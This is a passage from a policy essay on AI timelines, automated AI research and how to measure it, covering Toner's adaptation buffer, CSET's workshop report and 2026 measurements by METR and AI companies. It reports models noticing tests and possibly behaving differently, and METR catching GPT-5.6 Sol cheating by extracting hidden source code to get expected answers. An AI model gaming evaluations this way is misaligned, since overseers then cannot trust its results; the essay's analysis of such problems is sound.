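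Longer time horizons have made that kind of autonomy more practical. A system that can do three hours of skilled work by itself is less like an app that someone opens, asks a question and closes, though this doesn't show that the system has aims of its own. A more immediate problem for uncertainty-first advice is that some models had begun to generate comments that a situation looked like a test. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, officials can't rely on the results, however much they spend on measurement.

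### Short timelines, even among sceptics

The TED argument is incomplete, because people's current use of AI is a reason to regulate the AI they use, but not to prepare for far more capable systems that might be a century away. Toner gave a reason to prepare for those systems in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, published in April 2025 (Toner, 2025). Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought human-level AI might arrive in ten or twenty years. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would come within thirty and thought preparation was a waste of time. By 2025, Toner argued, industry leaders and many traditional sceptics gave estimates of about three to twenty years. She concluded that governments and researchers should start at once on measuring AI, learning to control it, arranging independent verification and building technical skill inside government.

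This is a forecast, although it gives a range of dates and relies on other people's estimates. Her case for starting now would be much weaker if human-level AI were eighty years away. In *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter doubted that the sceptics had changed their views and argued that timelines had shortened only among people in tech circles. The commenter described a room of computational physicists who had laughed when someone asked whether AI would soon replace them.

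The Forecasting Research Institute's survey is a better check than a roomful of physicists, and its result is mixed. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050, outside Toner's twenty-year window. But even allowing for the chance that it arrives later or never, the experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which is enough for her purpose. Patel is a good example of the sceptics she had in mind. According to Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, Patel's median date for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person is 2032, despite his trouble with the transcripts.

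Ord thinks no single date can sum up what experts know. His own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. He warns that ministers given such a wide range may pick whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns them against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because by then it will probably be too late for anything but a blunt, hurried response.

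Toner's argument depends only on a weak forecast, that advanced AI has a substantial chance of arriving before preparations could be finished. In 2024 she thought that researchers might see much more clearly how AI models work inside after five or ten more years, between 2029 and 2034. A 20% chance of advanced AI by 2039 is a good reason to begin that research now, but it isn't enough to determine how much a government should spend on it or which other programmes to cut.

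### The adaptation buffer

Toner gave a more specific plan for one danger, terrorists and criminals using AI to build biological weapons or attack infrastructure. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she replied to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from such people by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and adding safeguards.

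Toner objects that any given capability soon becomes cheap. The best model costs more to train every year, but the cost of matching a fixed level of performance falls dramatically. A government can follow the most advanced models by watching a few enormous computing clusters, but to stop everyone from getting help with engineering smallpox, it has to watch more people each year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil make anyone with a large plot of land a suspect.

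Toner calls the time society has to prepare before a dangerous capability spreads the *adaptation buffer*. It starts when people can clearly foresee that a model will have the capability, or at the latest when the first model has it, and ends when the capability is widely available. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued more generally, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, that controlling which systems exist gets harder as the number of developers grows, so governments should also reduce the harm that follows once a capability has spread.

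Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears and counts as widely available once that cost falls to $1 million. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, the buffer lasts ln(100) ÷ ln(*r*) years. The rates below are illustrative.

| Yearly fall in cost | Years until it costs $1 million | The same, with one extra year of warning | Years until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
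| 3 times | 4.2 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

A three-year programme to secure power companies' computers would finish in time at the slowest rate. At 6 times a year it would need the extra year of warning, and at 16 times a year even that would not be enough. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later, which suggests that officials shouldn't count on the slowest rate. The comparison is loose, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. The table also assumes that each new user has to train a model. If the developer publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, the buffer can end that day.

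Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can keep their newest models private for months or years, as many already did, and researchers can get better at forecasting specific dangerous capabilities. So her approach still depends on short-range predictions, which tests can inform. The extra year of warning lengthens the buffer by about a quarter at the slowest rate in the table and by 60% at the fastest, so these forecasts are most useful when AI is advancing quickly.

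For biological weapons, Toner thought the buffer had already begun by April 2025. OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats. She suggested screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to make vaccines quickly. For cyberattacks, she suggested training the operators of critical infrastructure and building the best models into defensive software before attackers could get equivalents. She called these suggestions a sketch because she is an expert in neither field. She didn't say who should declare that a buffer has begun. Without an office to do that, the start of a buffer can't trigger action, and each agency may assume it still has time.

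Some supporters of nonproliferation think Toner gives up on control too early. One commenter on *How powerful AIs get cheap* hopes that the United States and China would see a shared interest in keeping dangerous AI to themselves if the threat were severe enough. Toner accepts that adaptation could fail too. She wrote that she would not "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil.

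### Where Narayanan and Kapoor part from Toner

Narayanan and Kapoor support many of the same policies, although they expect slow change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly even when the methods improve quickly. They make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right, and want governments to fund research on risks and monitor how people use AI and how it fails. They recommend building resilience to catastrophic risks with measures such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and help for defenders who want to use AI.

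They also reject nonproliferation, partly because it would leave everyone dependent on a few companies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay that takes a similar view, adds that nonproliferation is hard to enforce. Nuclear nonproliferation took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was somewhat enforceable only because bombs require enriched uranium. Toner's story about the soil makes almost the same point.

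An official could therefore adopt much of this common programme without deciding who is right about how fast AI will progress. Toner disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the risk that people lose control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control, as they have with earlier technologies. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would help against machines more capable than people, because nobody has experience with that problem. So she leaves room for measures aimed at the most advanced systems, such as hardware that could verify an agreement between the United States and China, and export controls on chips.

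Officials would also need different indicators under each view. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, officials can watch how quickly hospitals and firms adopt AI, and will probably have years to respond. If Toner's worry is justified, adoption could still be low when a company's internal systems become dangerous, so officials would need to know what those systems can do before anyone outside the company uses them.

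## CSET's workshop report on AI that builds AI

The systems that AI companies use internally to build their next models are a hard case for anyone who advises governments without making predictions. Outsiders can't see these systems, experts disagree about where they will lead, and the worst outcomes could arrive quickly. In July 2025 CSET held a closed day-and-a-half workshop on the subject with AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) published the conclusions the following January in *When AI Builds AI*.

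CSET invited people who disagreed with one another. Thomas Larsen, one of the report's fourteen authors, had helped write *AI 2027*. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to change society slowly, took part but was not an author. Toner described the first session in *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, a February 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. She said Larsen, Kapoor, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic argued so fiercely that they continued through the coffee break.

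The participants agreed more readily about the present. Companies were already using their best models to help build better ones, often before releasing those models to the public. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. A company employee had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. Most of the benefit was in engineering, such as writing code and finding bugs. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), an interview study, had similarly found that researchers considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

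Toner and colleagues described two dangers if automation goes much further. People would understand and supervise less of the research, and they would have less time to respond to each new capability. In the worst case, AI research would speed up enormously in secret inside a company, and outsiders would notice little until the resulting systems began to act in the world. Participants disagreed widely about how likely this was, but they broadly agreed that it was possible and that governments and companies should start preparing.

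### Four models of automation

Participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. Toner and colleagues sorted these into four models.

In the *explosion* model, AI at first makes research perhaps 20% more productive. Better systems then take over more of the work, and the boost grows to 10 times, then 100, then 1,000. Research moves so fast that tasks that had seemed hard to automate are soon automated, and people end up doing almost none of the work. The *fizzle* model starts the same way, but each round of research produces too little to sustain the growth. Capabilities level off fairly early, even though AI is doing more and more of the work.

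Which of these happens depends on whether research speeds up faster than the problems get harder. Suppose, for illustration, that the first big improvement takes 12 months and that every improvement doubles the speed of research. If each one needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third takes less than 7. In theory, an unlimited number of improvements would fit into four years. If each one needs three times as much work as the last, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though research keeps getting faster. Someone who had seen only the first improvement could not tell whether progress would speed up or slow down.

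The third model uses *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer science about what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

A project might need 100 days, 80 for coding and running experiments and 20 for deciding what to study. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times faster, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did them instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can never exceed 5 times.

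| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share 10 times faster | That share 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50.3 times | 100 times |

Automating the last few per cent of the work raises the limit on the speed-up most. When the automated share goes from 95% to 99%, the limit rises from 20 times to 100 times. Two experts could therefore agree about nearly everything AI can do and still make very different forecasts. A measured speed-up doesn't show which model is right. METR later estimated that development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which would fit AI doing about 56% of the work ten times faster or all of it twice as fast. Only in the first case would the total speed-up be close to a limit, of about 2.3 times.

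Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks. In the fourth model, the *expanding pie*, researchers keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it. On the podcast, Toner compared this model to the history of programming. Programmers no longer use punch cards or write in the computer's own low-level language, but they have found plenty of other work to do.

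Workshop participants also disagreed about what an automated AI researcher could do outside AI. Some thought it self-evident that such a system would soon be good at most things. Others thought it would still need a lot of data from each new field, and in subjects like biology would have to wait for one experiment to finish before designing the next. If the second group is right, there would be a delay between a company fully automating its AI research and large effects elsewhere, and governments could use that time to respond.

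Toner told The Cognitive Revolution that people tend to answer three questions about AI progress together. One camp expects a short lead-up to rapid progress, a steep rise and a high ceiling, while the other expects a long lead-up, a gradual rise and a low ceiling. Her own default expectation is close to a mixture, in which AI levels off somewhere above human ability. Officials who hear only from the two camps could easily miss this possibility.

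### Can new evidence settle the dispute?

Toner and colleagues' most important conclusion is that it will be hard to tell from data, in advance, whether the fast or slow camp is right, because each camp can explain away results that seem to contradict its view.

The report's main example was computer use. In 2025 the best models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the model to the computer, and predict that performance would catch up once the software improved. Evidence of fast progress can also be interpreted both ways. If AI automates a growing share of research tasks, someone who expects slow progress can say that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so rapid progress on them only means that AI will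 reach the next obstacle sooner.

Jang, in *Underdetermination at the frontier*, connects this to an old problem in the philosophy of science. A prediction always rests on background assumptions, so when it fails, a scientist can keep the theory and change an assumption. Nineteenth-century astronomers saw that Uranus did not move as Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and astronomers found Neptune. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but that planet, Vulcan, did not exist, and Newton's theory was wrong. Jang warns that the evidence that settles the question about AI may arrive too late to prepare policy.

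The story of Le Verrier also suggests a partial remedy. Both of his excuses led to new predictions that astronomers could check by looking for a planet. Officials can ask the two camps for excuses that can be checked in the same way. The fast camp's excuse about software implied that models would soon learn to use computers, and the later record partly supports it. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, succeeded on 83.5% of the tasks in an established computer-use test, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder test from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 longer tasks, such as filing an expenses claim with evidence scattered across several programs. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and the same model completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

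The models no longer failed mainly because they couldn't handle the mouse and keyboard. They forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived halfway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. These failures gave people who expect slow progress a better example than their original one, which no longer held. People who expect fast progress can reply that these weaknesses will be overcome too. Toner and colleagues were right that one result wouldn't end the argument, but the argument did narrow to whether models can keep track of a long task.

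The two camps have tested the claim. At the workshop, Carlini pressed the others to name the first thing they disagreed about, and they were surprised to find no strong disagreement about the next few years. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists what Carlini, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan agreed on with Larsen and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors. They thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. So neither a record benchmark score nor a ridiculous mistake before then would contradict either camp's view.

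Some observations would count against the slow camp's view. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if "strong AGI" is developed and deployed within a decade. The group defined this as systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. That test comes too late to help officials prepare. According to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thread *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has also said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This test comes much earlier, but people could argue for a long time about whether a given product passed it.

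*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far. Its many authors include Narayanan, Toner and Steve Newman, another organiser of the workshop. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an AI agent, a model that works by itself with software tools. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

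The agents did all the engineering without help, but reviewers clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half of their model budget. They asked other AI systems to criticise their drafts, but when those systems found real problems, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing course. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one trial with a different model and software, and got similar results. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own methods. But researchers can repeat the test with each new generation of models. If agents began to pass it regularly on many different questions, the slow camp could no longer say that AI automates only tasks that are easy to specify and check.

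Jack Clark of Anthropic, who is on the other side of this debate, makes nearly the same distinction. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) concluded from public evidence that AI will automate AI research from end to end. Replying to a reader of his newsletter, Import AI, he was very confident about further gains in engineering but said there was little evidence of contributions at the frontier of science.

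The fast camp's predictions are harder to disprove early because they cover a wide range of dates. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives a window of 2 to 10 years for AI to enter a self-improvement loop. If no loop has started by the end of that window, the prediction will have been wrong, but officials can't wait that long to find out. Earlier evidence against the camp would be a company where AI does most of the work, including choosing research questions, while the measured pace of progress stays flat for several years. That would look much more like a fizzle than an explosion. The camp could still say that the loop needed more computing power, so it would have to state in advance how much.

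Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research isn't enough to produce AI that is superhuman across all domains. A sceptic who agrees could see AI research fully automated and still expect limited effects elsewhere.

Forecasters change their dates in response to evidence. When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, the median forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Larsen for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November, events and improvements to their forecasting model had moved these to 2030, 2035 and 2033. Kokotajlo has since moved back towards an early date. None of them gave up the idea of a self-improvement loop. New data can therefore change how soon officials need to be ready well before anyone can tell which camp is right.

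### What to measure

Despite these doubts, participants agreed that better indicators would be very valuable. Toner and colleagues listed fourteen indicators in three groups, and marked which seemed especially feasible to collect now and which would be especially valuable.

| Family | Indicator | Feasible now | Especially valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad abilities | Doing tasks that take people a long time | Yes | Yes |
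| | Doing "messy" tasks | | Yes |
| | Learning new facts, skills and ideas on the fly | | Yes |
| Benchmarks for AI research | Software and hardware engineering | Yes | |
| | Conducting experiments | Yes | |
| | Ideation | | |
| | Strategy and leadership | | |
| Signs inside companies | Distribution of research spending | | |
| | Hiring and employment patterns | | |
| | Size and sophistication of tasks given to AI | | Yes |
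| | The kinds of task that AI research involves | | |
| | Gap between internal and public models | Yes | |
| | Measurements of the pace of AI research | Yes | Yes |
| | Impressions of AI researchers | Yes | Yes |

Broad abilities and benchmarks can give early warning, since a model must be able to do something before a company can rely on it. METR's time horizons were one of the few good measures of broad abilities. "Messy" tasks, which have vague instructions, depend on a lot of context or involve other people, are hard to turn into tests that are easy to score. Signs inside companies reflect real use, but they may appear late, and companies often treat them as trade secrets. For instance, if AI took over research very quickly, companies might sideline their staff before any change showed up in hiring.

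The four benchmarks form a ladder, from the easiest research tasks to the hardest:

1. *Software and hardware engineering*, which includes coding, debugging and managing computer clusters.
2. *Conducting experiments*, from building them to analysing the data.
3. *Ideation*, or proposing experiments and working out what their results mean.
4. *Strategy and leadership*, which means setting a direction and running a whole research campaign.

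Full automation requires all four rungs. Toner and colleagues knew of benchmarks for the first two but none for the upper two, and warned that signs of progress there might not appear until shortly before full automation. As a partial workaround, they suggested measuring how long AI takes to climb from one rung to the next. This would help only if the rungs are about equally far apart, and the Amdahl and expanding-pie models both give reasons to doubt that. The two rejected papers are some of the first direct evidence about the upper rungs. They suggest that in mid-2026 AI was good at engineering and could run experiments, but chose and interpreted them badly.

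The marks reflect what was practical more than what would settle the dispute. The kinds of task that AI research involves got no mark, although tracking them is the most direct test of the expanding pie model. That model would gain support if researchers at a company kept taking on new work as AI took over the old, and lose support if they simply had less to do. The researchers' own impressions got both marks, although Toner and colleagues acknowledged that such impressions sometimes mislead.

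They also didn't assign the indicators to anyone. Two months later Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, did this for a similar list. Their paper, led from the research organisation GovAI, asks companies to track how researchers spend their time and whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research. It asks governments to build systems for confidential reporting, perhaps as totals for the whole industry, and suggests starting with four measures:

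- how far companies use AI in high-stakes decisions
- incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process
- how companies divide up their computing power
- how much of their research spending goes on capital

Independent researchers would design surveys and estimate what they can from public sources. An agency could turn this into a work plan much more easily than it could use CSET's table.

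### The advice to governments

Toner and colleagues wrote that automated AI research "warrants preparatory action now". But they wrote that, because of the high uncertainty, the workshop discussions "did not settle on strong policy recommendations", so they gave policymakers a range of options.

Participants were most interested in transparency. At the time, outsiders depended almost entirely on what companies chose to publish. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's new transparency law, SB 53, did little to reveal how far companies had automated their research. Governments could ask or require companies to disclose the key indicators, and could collect the most sensitive details privately while the public received a general account. In the United States, companies already had voluntary partnerships with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),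 the federal body that tests frontier models with their developers. If those weren't enough, the government could use existing powers, such as the Defense Production Act, or create new ones. Legislators could also protect whistleblowers who report dangerous but legal conduct, which most existing protections don't cover.

Toner and colleagues were cautious about legal requirements. Some participants with government experience said that companies were willing to share information informally, but that a strict law might put company lawyers in charge of what officials hear. Such a law might also keep requiring today's indicators after they had stopped being useful. Participants generally wanted more transparency but disagreed about how much should be mandatory and how much should be public.

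The low-regret measures were to strengthen society's defences against threats such as cyberattacks, write emergency plans for a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and prepare for upheaval in the job market. Toner and colleagues also suggested that regulators consider covering models that companies use only internally, and that the United States and its allies consider gathering intelligence on foreign companies. They thought access to computing power would probably matter a great deal if AI research became highly automated, so controls on computing power could slow competitors. This is a marked change from CSET's 2022 advice to attract talent rather than simply outspend rivals on computing. They concluded that someone still had to work out which policies would be enough to manage the extreme risks.

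This makes it easy for officials to wait. An official could read that experts hadn't agreed on strong recommendations, decide that the subject wasn't ready, and move on. The call for "preparatory action now" is unlikely to prevent this, because it doesn't specify who should do what by when. The problem is worse because, according to the report, new data may never settle the dispute in advance. An official who waits for the data could therefore wait until the outcome is obvious to everyone.

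In defence of Toner and colleagues, advice from a workshop carries weight because it reflects what the participants agreed on. If the organisers had added their own preferred law, sceptics could have dismissed the document as advocacy, including its finding that people on both sides thought an intelligence explosion was possible. Agreement can also come before action, as it did in the California case Toner described to ChinaTalk.

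An earlier agreement among six of the participants weakens this defence. Two months before CSET published its report, Larsen, Kapoor, Carlini and their co-authors agreed in Asterisk that governments should require frontier developers to be transparent about their safety measures. They also wanted independent auditors to evaluate models regularly during and after training, and governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Others at the workshop may have objected to these proposals. But Toner and colleagues, who cited the article in a footnote, could have presented them as a minimum that prominent members of both camps supported.

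Toner herself was firmer a few weeks after publication. She told The Cognitive Revolution that she didn't love how much freedom companies had to decide what to disclose. She again called for independent audits, which she said industry lobbying kept removing from proposed laws, and wanted regular updates that didn't depend on when a company released a model.

Triggers could have done more to prevent delay without requiring any more agreement about the future. A law could now require CAISI to report to Congress if AI agents pass, say, half of twenty trials like those of Kirgis and colleagues. Toner and colleagues noted that several companies' policies already used automated AI research as a trigger for stricter safety measures, but didn't propose a trigger for governments.

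### The five questions

A legislator could start immediately on whistleblower protection or emergency plans, but Toner and colleagues presented these as possibilities to consider, without saying which mattered most.

The report did not set a trigger or deadline. The ladder would have been a natural place for one, since it already ranks research tasks by difficulty.

No office received the task and money to collect the fourteen indicators. Toner and colleagues described CAISI as an existing channel for voluntary disclosure, but they did not suggest that it collect the indicators and did not estimate how many staff it would need to do so.

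The report can't show whether officials later postponed a decision and gave uncertainty as the reason. An official who wants to wait can point to its lack of strong recommendations, while a colleague who disagrees can point to the call for action in the first of its five main findings.

Some of the promised measurements appeared within the year, including the two trials on unpublished papers and METR's study of Anthropic. They depended on voluntary cooperation from the two papers' authors and from Anthropic.

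## How far the missing measurements were supplied in 2026

Toner and colleagues wanted better data on how long a task AI can do, how much research it already does inside companies, and how fast it is improving overall. By December 2026, officials could read new figures on all three. METR produced some, and most of the rest came from companies reporting on themselves.

### How METR fits a time horizon

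METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. For most of its hundred or more tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, a step that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also sets out. One way to write the curve is:

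chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which the agent has a 50% chance of success), and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and *k* is 0.85, the agent succeeds on 91% of one-hour tasks, 80% of tasks that take just over three hours, and 24% of tasks that take 64 hours.

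The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

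These numbers may not apply well to ordinary jobs. METR's human testers came to each task without background, like new hires, so an experienced employee would often need less time. Every task also has a result that a computer can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

### Why the measure reached its ceiling

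To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks long enough that the model fails many of them. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added Anthropic's Mythos preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Above that, the estimate depends on a few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

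OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed how little those few tasks could support. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
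| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | |

After METR discarded the attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR said OpenAI's review had changed none of its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

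If a law had ordered a review once any model reached a 40-hour horizon at 50% success, Sol would not have triggered it under METR's standard rule but would have under the other two. The law would therefore have to specify how to score cheating. It would also have to specify which version of the measure to use, because METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its older series in January and corrected a modelling mistake in March.

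In November, METR raised the limit of what it could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations of public models, and the rest of its title says these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would be able to finish tasks that take a person a working month in a little over seven months. METR would then need even longer tasks, and would have to pay people to spend weeks on each one or estimate how long they would take.

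### What the companies reported about their own research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate, so an error in how Claude judges Claude's work would also cause an error in the index.

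Even an accurate index would be a poor guide to how much Claude speeds up research. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did 26% of the original work instantly and helped with nothing else, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, which this index could largely miss. The index's rapid rise has still encouraged forecasts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude would lead research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

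OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration* (2026), its November update, estimated how often agents succeeded when working on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that fails at most day-long tasks when working alone could still be useful as an intern under direction, but an official who read only the September announcement might have imagined a more independent system.

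OpenAI also broke down the results by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports the company's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The figures understate the progress if staff handed over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to pick suitable tasks.

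Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses this kind of data to argue against METR's trend. On OpenAI's real research, agents still failed slightly more often than they succeeded at tasks of two to four hours. If The Information's figure for Astra uses METR's usual standard of 50% success, the horizon on METR's tasks is at least ten times longer. Naam also calculates that at 80% success, the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. METR describes its tasks as cleaner than real work, which is good reason to expect a gap but doesn't explain why the gap should widen. The changing mix of tasks at OpenAI might explain the widening, and four months of data are not enough to rule that out.

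Surveys of researchers are the weakest of these measures, though Toner and colleagues marked them as feasible and especially valuable. In May METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from Anthropic and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the company framed the questions. By October, staff in informal Slack polls estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. These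 answers show that researchers value the agents highly, but they don't measure how much sooner the next model will arrive.

### Two indexes, two answers

Officials could track the overall pace of AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale, so it can continue the index when models max out an old test. Outsiders can check much of it because it covers public models. According to iXBT, Epoch AI put progress at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index gave 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% higher. In August the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, noted that Epoch AI's data showed no recent acceleration, while Anthropic's suggested a new and steeper trend.

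Anthropic's public position was that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same August report, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

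METR's inside study then replaced that estimate. It compared growth in AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

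The result depends on the choice of models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods and fell to 1.4 when METR added other developers' models. Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and no other change in the trend. An official following the independent public index might therefore have missed an acceleration that Anthropic could already see in its own data.

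METR's figure has its own weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The redactions also prevent outsiders from repeating the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that they cover most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

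### A trigger that nobody could read

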